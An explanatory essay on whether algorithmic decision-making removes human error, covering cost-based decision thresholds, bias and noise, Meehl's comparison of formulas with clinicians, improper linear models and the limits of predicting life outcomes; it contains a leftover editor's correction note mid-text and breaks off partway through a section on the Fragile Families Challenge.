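# Can algorithmic decision-making eliminate human error? Prediction, goals and reliance on automated advice

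## What an algorithmic decision consists of, and what counts as an error

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of a fixed procedure, normally run on a computer, to make a decision or to advise the person who makes it. Judges see risk scores before they rule on bail, hospitals use software to flag scans for a second look, banks screen card payments for fraud, and welfare agencies run automated checks to select claims for investigation. The idea predates computers. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes a score that the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked on with the Illinois Parole Board in the 1920s, which counted how many of 21 favourable factors each prisoner had.

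Organisations adopt algorithmic decision systems to save money and to treat similar cases the same way, and many also hope to eliminate human error. How reasonable that hope is depends on which part of the decision the algorithm performs and what counts as an error.

### The parts of a decision

Suppose a clinic has two options: call a patient back for a further scan, or leave things as they are. To choose between them, it needs a prediction, which here is the probability that the patient has the disease. It also needs a valuation of how bad a needless scan would be and how bad it would be to miss the disease. Finally, it needs a decision rule that turns the prediction and the valuation into an action.

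Many systems that people call decision algorithms do only part of this work. A risk score is a prediction, and a clinic with a score of 0.3 in front of it still cannot act until it has settled how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, interpret recent advances in AI as better prediction, and give the name "judgment" to the separate job of determining the payoffs. (Psychologists use the same word for a person's estimate of a quantity or a chance, which is its meaning in the rest of this discussion.)

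The list of options is easy to overlook. A system that scores defendants for detention or release will never recommend texting them a reminder of the hearing unless somebody has put that option on the list. In an influential 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared formulas with expert judgment, but only on questions with a small set of possible outcomes. Recht notes that Meehl thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions.

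### From a probability to an action

Utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is. To find the expected utility of an option, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. This gives the average utility of taking that option many times in the same situation. The standard decision rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility or, when outcomes are measured as costs, the lowest expected cost. Other rules use no probabilities, for situations in which nobody has reliable ones. Utility and cost can be measured in units other than money, such as wasted time or the severity of an illness (Elkan, 2001, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*).

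With two options and two states of the world, the rule is a single threshold. Suppose a correct call has zero loss, a false alarm has loss C_false and a miss has loss C_miss. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease.

- If the clinic calls the patient back, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false.
- If it does not, the expected cost is p × C_miss.

Calling back is the better choice when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false. Adding p × C_false to both sides gives p × (C_false + C_miss) > C_false, and so the clinic should act when

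p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 4, the threshold for calling a patient back is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. For a patient with a probability of 0.3, calling back has an expected loss of 0.7 and doing nothing has an expected loss of 1.2, so the clinic should call the patient back. For a patient at 0.1 the figures are 0.9 and 0.4, so it should not. At 0.2 both options have an expected loss of 0.8.

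So the clinic will rightly call back many people who are probably healthy. The threshold rises to 0.5, where one acts on whatever is more likely, only when the two errors are equally bad. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) start from the same formula in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* and point out that anyone who ranks models by plain accuracy has assumed that false alarms and misses are equally bad.

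Doctors know the formula as the threshold model. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the classic version by Pauker and Kassirer, in which B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + B/H), which for B = 4 and H = 1 is again 0.2. Real thresholds vary enormously with the two quantities. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (2023)|

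[Correction for the editor: delete the broken label at the end of the paragraph above. I put a year in it that the source page does not give. The sentence continues correctly below.]

*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two extremes: clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

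The threshold can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of card payments, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer, approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%. This means that refusing a payment can be the right decision even when the payment is very probably legitimate.

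Two conditions must hold before anyone applies the formula. The first is that the same event must not enter both the probability and the utilities. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that this sometimes happens when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a new blood clot. They propose taking the underlying condition as certain and comparing the risk of the event with the harm of treatment divided by the share of events that treatment prevents. If a drug causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of clots, treatment is worthwhile above a clot risk of 2.5% for a patient who minds a bleed and a clot equally, and above 5% for one who minds a bleed twice as much.

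The score must also be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the cases scored at 80% should turn out positive. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, prove that the best rule for someone who has only the score is to correct it to the true rates and then apply the threshold. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average. If half the patients scored at 0.15 have a true risk of 0.05 and the other half 0.25, the score is calibrated, but the clinic still fails to call back some patients it should have.

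### Mistakes and bad luck

A mistake is a choice that was worse than an available alternative, given the information at hand, so a sound choice can turn out badly without being a mistake. Suppose that 1,000 patients each have a 10% chance of disease, and that a missed case counts as a loss of 4 and an unnecessary scan as a loss of 1. If the clinic calls none of them back, it will miss about 100 cases, a loss of 400. If it calls them all back, it will scan about 900 healthy people, a loss of 900. Calling none of them back is the right choice, and the 100 missed cases are not evidence of a mistake. A clinic that fails to call back a patient with a 30% chance of disease has made a mistake, even if the patient turns out to be healthy.

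Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, argue that information that arrives only after a decision is irrelevant to its quality. One of their cases is a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. Even if the life expectancy of 70 applies only to survivors, he can expect 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years with surgery and 10 without. Someone who puts great weight on the next few years might reasonably decline. But if he reasonably chose surgery, dying in the operation would not make his choice a bad one.

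Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can give some evidence of what the decision-maker knew, when nobody else has that information, and can correct beliefs about probabilities in similar cases. If 250 of the 1,000 patients given a 10% risk of illness fall ill, the scores were almost certainly too low, although no single illness could have shown this.

### Bias and noise

Mistakes in a decision often begin with mistakes in an estimate. Suppose that five judges independently estimate a quantity whose true value is 10.

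| Judge | Estimate | Error | Squared error | Distance from the mean of 13 | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 2 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 14 | 4 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 9 |
| D | 16 | 6 | 36 | 3 | 9 |
| E | 13 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 13 | 3 | 13 | 0 | 4 |

The average error, 3, is the bias. The scatter of the estimates around their own mean is the noise, and its usual measure is the variance, here 4. The mean squared error is 13, and

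mean squared error = bias squared + variance = 9 + 4 = 13

The equation always holds. Each judge's error is the bias plus that judge's distance from the mean. Squaring this sum produces a cross term, which averages to zero across the judges because their distances from the mean average to zero.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman explained the same equation to Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, and stressed that noise is statistical, so nobody can identify it in a single judgment. An organisation can measure noise without knowing the truth, by giving several employees the same case and comparing their answers. Measuring bias requires the true value, or a good substitute for it. Kahneman uses the word "noise" only for unwanted variability, so differences between film reviews don't count, because nobody wants every reviewer to write the same review.

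A fixed formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, so it has no noise of this kind. It may still be biased, however, and its consistency helps only if its answer is close enough to the truth. In the example, a formula that returned 13 would have a mean squared error of 9, which is lower than the judges' error. One that returned 15 would have a mean squared error of 25, and the noisy panel would be the better choice.

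A large error in an estimate may also not affect the decision. With the clinic's threshold of 0.2, estimating a true risk of 0.3 as 0.5 leads to the same action. Estimating a true risk of 0.15 as 0.25 is a smaller error, but it leads to a needless call-back and raises the expected cost from 0.6 to 0.85.

### Kinds of algorithm

The simplest algorithms are hand-written rules. Recht gives the example of a tax credit, where fixed limits on income and expenses determine who qualifies. Such a rule need not predict anything, because the people who wrote it set the criteria in advance. The quality of its decisions depends on the limits they chose.

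Optimisation searches a set of options for the one that scores highest on a stated measure. A hospital might use it to draw up a staff rota, with a formula that penalises uncovered shifts and long runs of nights. Statistical prediction takes the rate at which an outcome occurred in similar past cases and uses it as the probability for a new case.

Machine learning automates building the predictor. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two algorithms that people often confuse. The "trainer" uses past data to find the scoring function that does best on a chosen objective, and the "screener" is that function, which scores each new applicant. People choose the trainer's objective and data, so an error in either can affect every score the screener produces.

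A language model is a machine-learning system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A hospital can use one to generate a recommendation from a patient's notes. The recommendation may combine the prediction, the valuation and the decision rule in prose, without stating a probability or a threshold that anyone can check. Many such systems also select words partly at random, so the same notes can produce different recommendations on different runs, which is noise even though no human judge is involved.

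### Advice and full automation

Automation can cover gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, or carrying out that action. A system that shows a judge a risk score automates some of the analysis and leaves the choice to the judge. A system that blocks a card payment within a second automates all four steps. The difference matters in European data protection law because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects.

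Some arrangements fall between these two, automating the clear cases and sending the rest to a person. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives the division with the lowest expected cost for a calibrated score. In the clinic's case, suppose that a specialist's review costs 0.4 and always gives the right answer. Automatic dismissal then has the lowest expected cost when the risk is below 0.1, automatic call-back when it is above 0.6, and review when it is in between. If a review costs 0.8 or more, it never lowers the expected cost.

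Specialists do not always reach the right answer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) argue in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. The accuracy of automated advice can therefore differ from the accuracy of the decisions people make with it.

### The claim in its strong and weak forms

Replacing the people who now decide with a well-built algorithm can still leave human error, because people choose the options, the records, the objective and the costs. A mistake in any of these is a human error even if a computer carries it out perfectly. Such mistakes count against the strong claim that algorithms eliminate all human error, but bad luck does not, since no procedure could remove it.

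The weak form is that algorithms make fewer errors of some kinds, in some kinds of decision, than the people who would otherwise decide. Kleinberg and colleagues take a similar position on discrimination. They see large possible gains but write that algorithms "change the landscape – they do not eliminate the problem". The evidence that formulas often beat unaided judges is relevant only to the weak form. A fair test of that form compares the algorithm and the people on the same cases and weighs false alarms against misses in the same way for both.

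## Why a formula usually beats unaided judgment

Researchers have tested the weak claim for almost a century, mostly in psychology, medicine and criminal justice. The work took its present form in a 1954 book by Meehl, who asked whether a specialist or a statistical formula better predicts what will happen to a person when both have the same information about that person.

### The terms of the comparison

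Meehl compared formulas and human judges only on questions with few possible outcomes, and he required both to work from the same data. He scored them on their records over many cases, so a brilliant guess counted no more than any other correct answer.

Recht explains that Meehl separated the kind of data from the way of combining it. The data could be test scores, interview notes, or a clinician's impression of a patient's mood, as long as someone recorded the impression in a form the formula could use. "Clinical" judgment in this literature means any informal weighing of evidence in a specialist's head, so loan officers and parole interviewers count as clinicians too.

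Meehl also required a fair test of the formula. A formula with many adjustable weights can fit the cases it was built on partly by luck. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, list the accepted remedies: testing the formula on holdout data (cases not used to build it), fixing the weights in advance, or using a sample so large that luck hardly matters.

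Some psychologists of the time thought it was a fallacy to predict an individual's behavior from group statistics. Gordon Allport wrote in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. In Allport's view, he will either reoffend or not, and the causes lie in his own life. But the epidemiologist Bradford Hill argued in 1952 that if every patient were unique, doctors would have no basis for treatment either, because they too choose treatments by what they have seen happen before. Hill's argument removes one reason for exempting clinicians from comparison with formulas, though it does not prove that formulas are better.

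### What the comparisons found

Burgess reported on his parole score in 1928. One of the 68 men with at least 16 of the 21 favourable factors reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. He then used a cut-off of ten favourable factors to compare the score with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists.

| Forecaster | Correct among men judged unlikely to violate parole | Correct among men judged likely to violate parole |
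|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's score | 86% | 51% |

The score barely beat the better psychiatrist in one column and tied in the other, but neither psychiatrist matched it in both. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the score had to classify every man.

Later studies mostly had similar results. Recht summarises a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) that Grove and colleagues published in 2000, which compared formulas with clinicians on 136 predictions. The formula was better by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two were within about five points of each other in 48%, and the clinicians were clearly better in less than 6%. The formulas also tended to win by larger margins than the clinicians did.

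*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners, drawn from 56 years of research. Of the 48 comparisons in the strictest sample, 52% favoured the statistical method, 38% were about even and 10% favoured the clinician. On average, the statistical method was 13% more accurate.

Formulas win about half of these comparisons and tie most of the rest, so "usually beats" is a slight exaggeration if it means a clear win every time. A tie still matters to an organisation paying for predictions, because a formula costs far less to run than a specialist.

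Formulas that beat human judgment are often not very accurate themselves. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of parole in Pennsylvania in which interviewers rated prisoners on their prospects under supervision and their risk of future crime. About a quarter of those released failed within a year. Researchers measured accuracy by the correlation between prediction and outcome, which is 0 when the two have no linear relationship and 1 when they line up perfectly. The best of the interviewers' ratings had a correlation of 0.06. A formula using the type of offence, the number of convictions and the number of prison rule violations had a correlation of 0.22. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in outcomes that the prediction accounts for, which was about 5% for the formula and less than half a percent for the interviewers.

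The study could follow only prisoners whom the board had released, so the interviewers may have been more accurate about the men who stayed in prison. Dawes and colleagues reply that critics have to invent a new explanation like this for each study, without data to support it. That is a fair argument against dismissing the whole literature, but it doesn't resolve the doubt about this study.

### Inconsistency between people and within them

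One advantage of a fixed formula is that it has no noise. In Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman describes a "noise audit" he conducted to measure the noise among an insurance company's specialists. The company wrote realistic cases like those its underwriters priced every day, and about 50 underwriters each put a dollar value on them. The noise between any two underwriters is the difference between their premiums divided by the average of the two. For example, premiums of $14,500 and $25,500 differ by $11,000 and average $20,000, which gives a difference of 55%.

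That was in fact the median figure for the company's underwriters, according to *How noisy is your company*, a strategy+business article on the book *Noise* by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. For claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, the median was 43%. When the three asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected among experts, the median answer was 10%.

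If two people set premiums that differ by 55%, at least one of them must be far from the right premium, even though the audit could not determine what that was.

Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that noise also occurs within one person, who may give different answers to the same problem on two occasions without recognising it. Replacing each underwriter with a formula that imitates them would remove this variation, but the company would still have 50 different pricing policies. It would need one formula for everyone to remove the differences between underwriters as well.

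### A formula that imitates the judge

Psychologists have tried the first of these replacements many times. They give a specialist a set of cases, find the weighted sum of the inputs that best reproduces the specialist's answers, and use this sum in the specialist's place. Although the formula is fitted only to the specialist's answers and never to real outcomes, it often predicts those outcomes better than the specialist does.

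The psychologist Lewis Goldberg published the best-known example in 1970. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists judged from 11 personality-test scores whether patients were neurotic or psychotic, and Goldberg compared their answers with later diagnoses based on fuller information. For 26 of the 29, a model of the psychologist's own judgments was more accurate than the psychologist. The average gain was small, from a correlation of 0.28 to 0.31.

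The lens model, a standard way of analysing such judgments, explains how this can happen. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, give its equation:

accuracy of the judge = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_s²) × √(1 − R_e²)

- R_e is how well the best weighted sum of the inputs predicts the outcome.
- R_s is how well a weighted sum reproduces the judge's own answers.
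- G is the correlation between the predictions of these two sums.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge tends to depart from her usual policy in the right direction.

The model of the judge has an accuracy of G × R_e. With G at 0.9, R_e at 0.5 and R_s at 0.8, the model scores 0.45. If C is zero, the judge scores 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36, because her departures from her own policy are unrelated to the outcome and reduce her accuracy by a fifth. But if C is 0.2, her departures reflect real insight and add about 0.10, so she scores 0.46 and narrowly beats her model.

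The argument for replacing her therefore depends on C being small. Dawes and colleagues report that C is consistently small, meaning that the part of a judgment that no weighted sum reproduces has little or no relation to the outcome.

Kaufmann and Wittmann's own results are more mixed. They pooled 35 studies covering 52 tasks. The model beat the judge in 42 of them, and the average gain in correlation was 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices, who were mostly students, and 0.03 for experts. The 95% confidence interval for experts ran from −0.07 to 0.10, so the data are compatible with no gain. When they corrected for measurement error and similar distortions, the overall gain rose to 0.23, though on a smaller set of tasks. A model that imitates an inexperienced judge therefore seems to do better than the judge, and one that imitates an expert seems rarely to do much worse.

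One apparent exception depended on how the data were scaled. In 1976 Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict from five financial ratios which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers averaged 74% correct, and models built to imitate them averaged 72%. Goldberg noticed that some of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, rescaled them and rebuilt the models. After that, 72% of the models were more accurate than the officers they imitated. The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, classified 80% of the firms correctly.

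### Why crude weights are good enough

If the models did better because they captured what was valid in the experts' thinking, a model with arbitrary weights should do worse. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested this, as Dawes reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). They kept the sign of each input's weight, so that higher grades always counted in an applicant's favour, but drew its size at random. They built 10,000 such models for each data set and also tried weighting every input equally. The figures are correlations with the outcome.

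| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

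The random weights roughly matched or beat the models of the judges, and equal weights did better still. The judges' figure in the last row is shaky because the comparison with the admissions committee used only 23 students, a problem the other rows do not have.

The result makes sense because weighted sums tend to be correlated when each input has the same sign in all of them. Take two uncorrelated inputs X and Y, each with a variance of 1. The sum X + 2Y gives Y twice the weight of X, and 2X + Y does the reverse. Their covariance is 2 + 2 = 4 and each has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so their correlation is 4/5 = 0.8. When the inputs are positively correlated, as grades and test scores usually are, the correlation between the sums is even higher.

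Inputs have to be on the same scale before they are added together. Dawes gives the example of two graduate applicants, one with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers would in effect ignore the grades. If test scores among applicants average 650 with a standard deviation of 50, and grades average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the first applicant is 2 standard deviations above average on the test and 1 below on grades, for a total of 1. The second is 0.6 above on the test and 1 above on grades, for a total of 1.6, and ranks higher. Few people can do this calculation in their heads, and many who judge applicants do not know the averages and standard deviations it requires.

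Fitted weights should in principle predict best, but only if there are enough data to estimate them. Dawes says this takes 15 or 20 cases for each input. The psychiatric study had 861 patients and 11 inputs, about 78 patients for each, and fitted weights predicted best by a wide margin. The studies of student grades had 90 students and 10 inputs, only 9 students for each, and equal weights did better. With few cases, fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample, which is learning error.

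Specialists are still needed to decide which inputs to include and in which direction each one counts, and often to do the measuring. In a 1972 study by Einhorn, pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, rated nine features of each and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the pathologists' ratings of the nine features did predict survival, though modestly. The pathologists had seen something relevant in the slides but lost it when they combined what they had seen into a single judgment.

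A weighted sum works only when a higher value of an input is consistently better or consistently worse, whatever the other inputs are. It handles body temperature badly, for example, because very high and very low values are both dangerous, unless someone first recodes temperature as distance from normal.

### The best prediction under average scoring

Recht offers a more general explanation, which does not depend on how people think. Suppose each person has a record x and an outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who has only the record must give the same prediction to everyone with the same record. A scoring function S(p, y) gives the penalty for predicting p when the outcome is y, and the forecaster's score is the average penalty over all N people.

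Now sort the people into groups with identical records. Let n_x be the number of people in a group and q_x the share of them for whom the event happened. The average penalty is then

sum over groups of (n_x / N) × [q_x × S(p_x, 1) + (1 − q_x) × S(p_x, 0)]

Each group has its own term, so one can choose the best prediction for each group separately. For any given scoring function, that prediction depends only on the group's outcome rate, q_x, because nothing else in the square brackets affects the choice.

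The Brier score, a common choice for probabilities, sets the penalty at (p − y)². The term in brackets then works out as

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and is smallest when p equals q. Take 100 patients with identical records, of whom 30 turn out to be ill. A forecaster who gives all of them 0.3 has an average penalty of 0.21. A doctor who gives half of them 0.2 and the other half 0.4, without being able to tell who is ill, averages 0.22. The extra 0.01 is the price of treating identical cases differently.

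Nobody knows the rates in advance, so a formula estimates them from past cases. Recht states that this works only to the extent that new cases resemble old ones.

### The broken leg

Meehl's most famous illustration involves someone who, unlike the doctor in that example, knows something that isn't in the record. Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so an actuarial table predicts that he will go this Friday. But he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this will put the chance near zero, and the table will be wrong because it doesn't account for his injury.

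Meehl accepted that clinicians may notice such things, but he replied that we can check how often they are right when they think they have. If a clinician overrules the table ten times over 100 Fridays and is right eight times, the table would have been right in only two of those cases, so her overrides produce six more correct predictions. If she is right only three times, the table would have been right in seven, and her overrides produce four fewer. Whether they help depends on this count and not on how sure she felt, which is what Meehl meant when he wrote that "always the actuary will have the final word."

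The reply is sound, but it assumes that overrides are common enough to count. If a clinician meets only one broken leg in a career, there are too few cases to calculate a success rate for either her or the formula. One can pool all her overrides, as Meehl suggests, but the combined rate may hide a few excellent reasons for departing from the formula among many poor ones. A sensible organisation would record the reason for each override, so that it can count the different kinds separately and add the useful ones to the formula.

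An experiment in graduate admissions at the University of Oregon suggests that apparent broken legs, the unusual facts that seem to justify overriding a formula, often don't justify it. Dawes had found that a cut-off on grades and test scores would have removed 55% of the applicants whom the committee considered and later rejected, without losing anyone it accepted. The following year he told his colleagues that they would see only applicants above the cut-off, but secretly included any applicant below it who seemed to have some special strength. The colleagues did not notice, and rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each of them, there was an applicant above the cut-off with a comparable strength.

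This shows that the cut-off reproduced what the committee would have decided. Oregon never admitted the rejected applicants, so the result can't show whether they would have done badly.

### Did the metric settle the contest in advance?

Recht calls Meehl's contest "a rigged game". He argues that once everyone agrees to score predictions by averages, the best method is bound to be statistical. He calls this metrical determinism.

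The derivation supports part of the charge. No forecaster using only the record can beat the true group rates under any scoring function of the kind Recht considers. Weighting misses and false alarms differently would not help a clinician, because the best choice could still be calculated from the rates.

But the formulas in the studies did not have the true group rates. Burgess counted favourable factors, and Corrigan and Dawes used random weights. When predictions are scored on average, some statistical rule is mathematically unbeatable on a given record, but this does not guarantee that a crude approximation to it will beat experienced people. They could in principle have learned the rates from their own cases well enough to match or beat the crude rules. That these rules so often do better is therefore an empirical finding about specialists, who did better in up to a tenth of the comparisons.

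The charge has more force against the choice of what to score. A parole board might release a man early so that he can see his dying mother, knowing that this adds a little to the risk of reoffending. A study that counts only reoffences would record the added risk but not the board's reason for accepting it, so a formula's better score in that study would not show that it does better on other outcomes. Recht points out that doctors and judges often consider benefits that the evaluation leaves out, and that these benefits tend to disappear when an institution turns its decisions into machine-readable data.

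Recht also argues that people affected by a decision care more about its effect on them than about the average. This is true, but it is a weaker reason to prefer the clinician. A patient who does not know whether he is an exception will still want the method that is right more often for patients like him, unless his doctor's record gives him reason to think the doctor can recognise exceptions.

### Where doctors match the rules

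Formulas do less well in reviews of medical diagnosis than in the psychological literature. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, found 31 studies that compared doctors with statistical rules on the same patients, for conditions ranging from blood clots to broken ankles. They looked at how many people each method judged free of the disease, and how many of those people were in fact ill.

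In 36 of the 46 comparisons (78%), the rule and the doctors missed a similar proportion of cases. In nine of those 36, however, the rule cleared more people and so would have saved some testing. The rule missed a larger proportion of cases in eight comparisons and a smaller proportion in two. No rule both missed fewer cases and cleared more people than the doctors in the same comparison.

Sanders and colleagues attribute most of the differences to thresholds. One of their studies followed 8,138 emergency patients with a suspected clot in the lung, of whom 561 had one. Doctors cleared patients if they judged the chance of a clot to be below 15%, and caught 71% of the clots. A checklist called the PERC rule, which clears a patient only if none of its warning signs is present, caught 96%. But the doctors correctly cleared 69% of the patients without a clot, and the rule only 25%. These percentages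 imply that the rule would miss about 140 fewer clots and send about 3,300 more patients without a clot for tests. The doctors were more accurate overall, but overall accuracy counts both kinds of error equally. The rule is the better choice only if a missed clot is at least 24 times as bad as a needless test.

The doctors in these studies had advantages they would not have had under Meehl's terms. They had usually seen the patient, and may have picked up signs that the rule did not include. In most comparisons they also filled in a structured form beforehand, which may have made their judgments more consistent. However, the review rated 27 of the 31 studies as having a high or unclear risk of bias on at least two counts, and one of the most common problems was likely to favour the rules. Together, these studies suggest that a doctor at the bedside often does as well as a short checklist.

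Even a rule that only matches the average doctor may be useful. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared*, a set of notes begun in 2004, suggests that a rule might improve a bad clinician's judgment even if it can't help a good one, but says this would be very hard to assess. About half of the studies that Sanders and colleagues reviewed did not report how experienced the doctors were.

### Whether language models keep the advantage

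The meta-analyses of 2000 and 2006 compared human judgment with fixed formulas applied to coded records. Their results do not carry over to a language model that reads a patient's file and writes a recommendation. Such a model is also an algorithm, but it may lack the properties that helped the formulas outperform people.

Burgess's score used only 21 yes-or-no factors, so the way a clerk wrote up a prisoner's history could not affect it. A language model takes the wording itself as its input. If an operator turns off the random selection of words, repeated runs on identical text will agree more closely, but two files that give the same facts in a different order can still produce different answers. Dawes and colleagues list immunity to framing, the effect of describing the same facts or options in another way, among the advantages of statistical models, but a language model's design does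 not provide this immunity.

A hospital can find out how much this matters by running a noise audit on the model. It would give the model the same cases several times, then again with the facts reordered and the sentences reworded, and compare the answers. Suppose the model puts a patient's risk at 0.12, 0.16 and 0.24 for three versions of the same file. The clinic's threshold for a further scan is 0.2, so the patient would get one only if the third version were on file.

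Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. If a model's estimates have a bias of 3 and a variance of 4, like the five judges' estimates earlier, the mean squared error of a single answer is 9 + 4 = 13. The average of four independent answers has a variance of 1 and a mean squared error of 10. More repetitions cannot bring the error below 9, because the bias is the same each time. Repeating one version of the file also doesn't remove the effect of its wording, so the versions have to vary too.

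Bias may be the harder problem. Language models learn from text that people wrote and can reproduce the errors of judgment in it. A hospital that replaces 50 doctors with one model may have less noise but a bias that affects every patient. Asking the same model for a second opinion will not reveal that bias. To detect it, the hospital needs to compare the model's judgments with patient outcomes, or at least test the model on pairs of cases that differ only in something that should make no difference.

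A hospital could also use a language model in a way closer to the division of labour in Einhorn's study, with the model extracting the relevant features from the notes and a fixed formula combining them. Recht notes that such models can now process detailed health records, which greatly widens what counts as machine-readable. The model would still make some errors in reading the file, but a nurse can check a recorded feature against the notes much more easily than an overall impression. If the hospital suspects that the model's overall impression contains something the formula misses, it can add the impression as another input and see whether predictions on holdout data improve.

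## How far individual outcomes can be predicted

The parole formula in the Pennsylvania study predicted outcomes better than the interviewers did, but it accounted for only about 5% of the variation. A parole board could ask for a better formula if this one was badly built, but no formula based on the prisoners' files will do much better if those files don't record the factors that decide whether a man reoffends.

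### Irreducible error and learning error

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, separate these two possibilities with an equation. They call people "observationally identical" if they have the same values on every variable in the record. As with the patients who had identical records in the previous section, the best single prediction for such people under squared error is their average outcome. Let x be a person's record, y the outcome, f(x) the model's prediction and m(x) the true average outcome for people with that record. Then

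average of (y − f(x))² = average of (y − m(x))² + average of (f(x) − m(x))²

The first term on the right is the irreducible error, which depends on how much people with identical records differ. The second is the learning error, which depends on how far the model's predictions are from the true averages.

In a simplified example, two pupils have identical records at age nine, and nobody else has the same record. At 15, one has a grade average of 2.5 and the other 3.5, so the true average for that record is 3.0. A model that predicts 3.2 for both has squared errors of 0.49 and 0.09, which average 0.29. Of this, 0.25 is irreducible error and 0.04 is learning error. A perfect model would predict 3.0 for both pupils and still be off by half a grade point for each.

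For a yes-or-no outcome, this equation becomes the Brier score formula in the previous section, where q(1 − q) is the irreducible error and (p − q)² is the learning error.

When a model is inaccurate, people often ask for more data, which Lundberg and colleagues point out can mean more cases, more variables, or both. More cases reduce the learning error but not the irreducible error. More variables can reduce the irreducible error, because they can help distinguish people who looked identical, but they also make the true averages harder to learn. Thirty-three yes-or-no questions allow more than 8 billion combinations of answers, roughly one for each person alive. Hardly anyone in the data will match a new case exactly, so the model has to rely on assumptions about how the variables combine, and wrong assumptions add learning error. Adding both cases and variables can lower or raise the total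 error, depending on whether there are enough new cases to learn about the new variables.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, tested how well researchers could predict how individual lives turn out from unusually rich records. The records came from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000, which surveyed their families at the birth and again when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They included interviews with parents, teachers and the children, psychological tests, and observations of the home.

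The organisers gave researchers 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the child's first nine years. For half of the families, they also released six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's perseverance, eviction, material hardship, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. Researchers had to predict the same outcomes for other families, and 160 teams submitted valid entries.

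The score was the holdout R-squared:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions) / (sum of squared errors from predicting the training average for everyone)

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model did no better than predicting the average for everyone. The score can be negative, because a model that fits chance patterns in its training data may do worse than the average on new cases.

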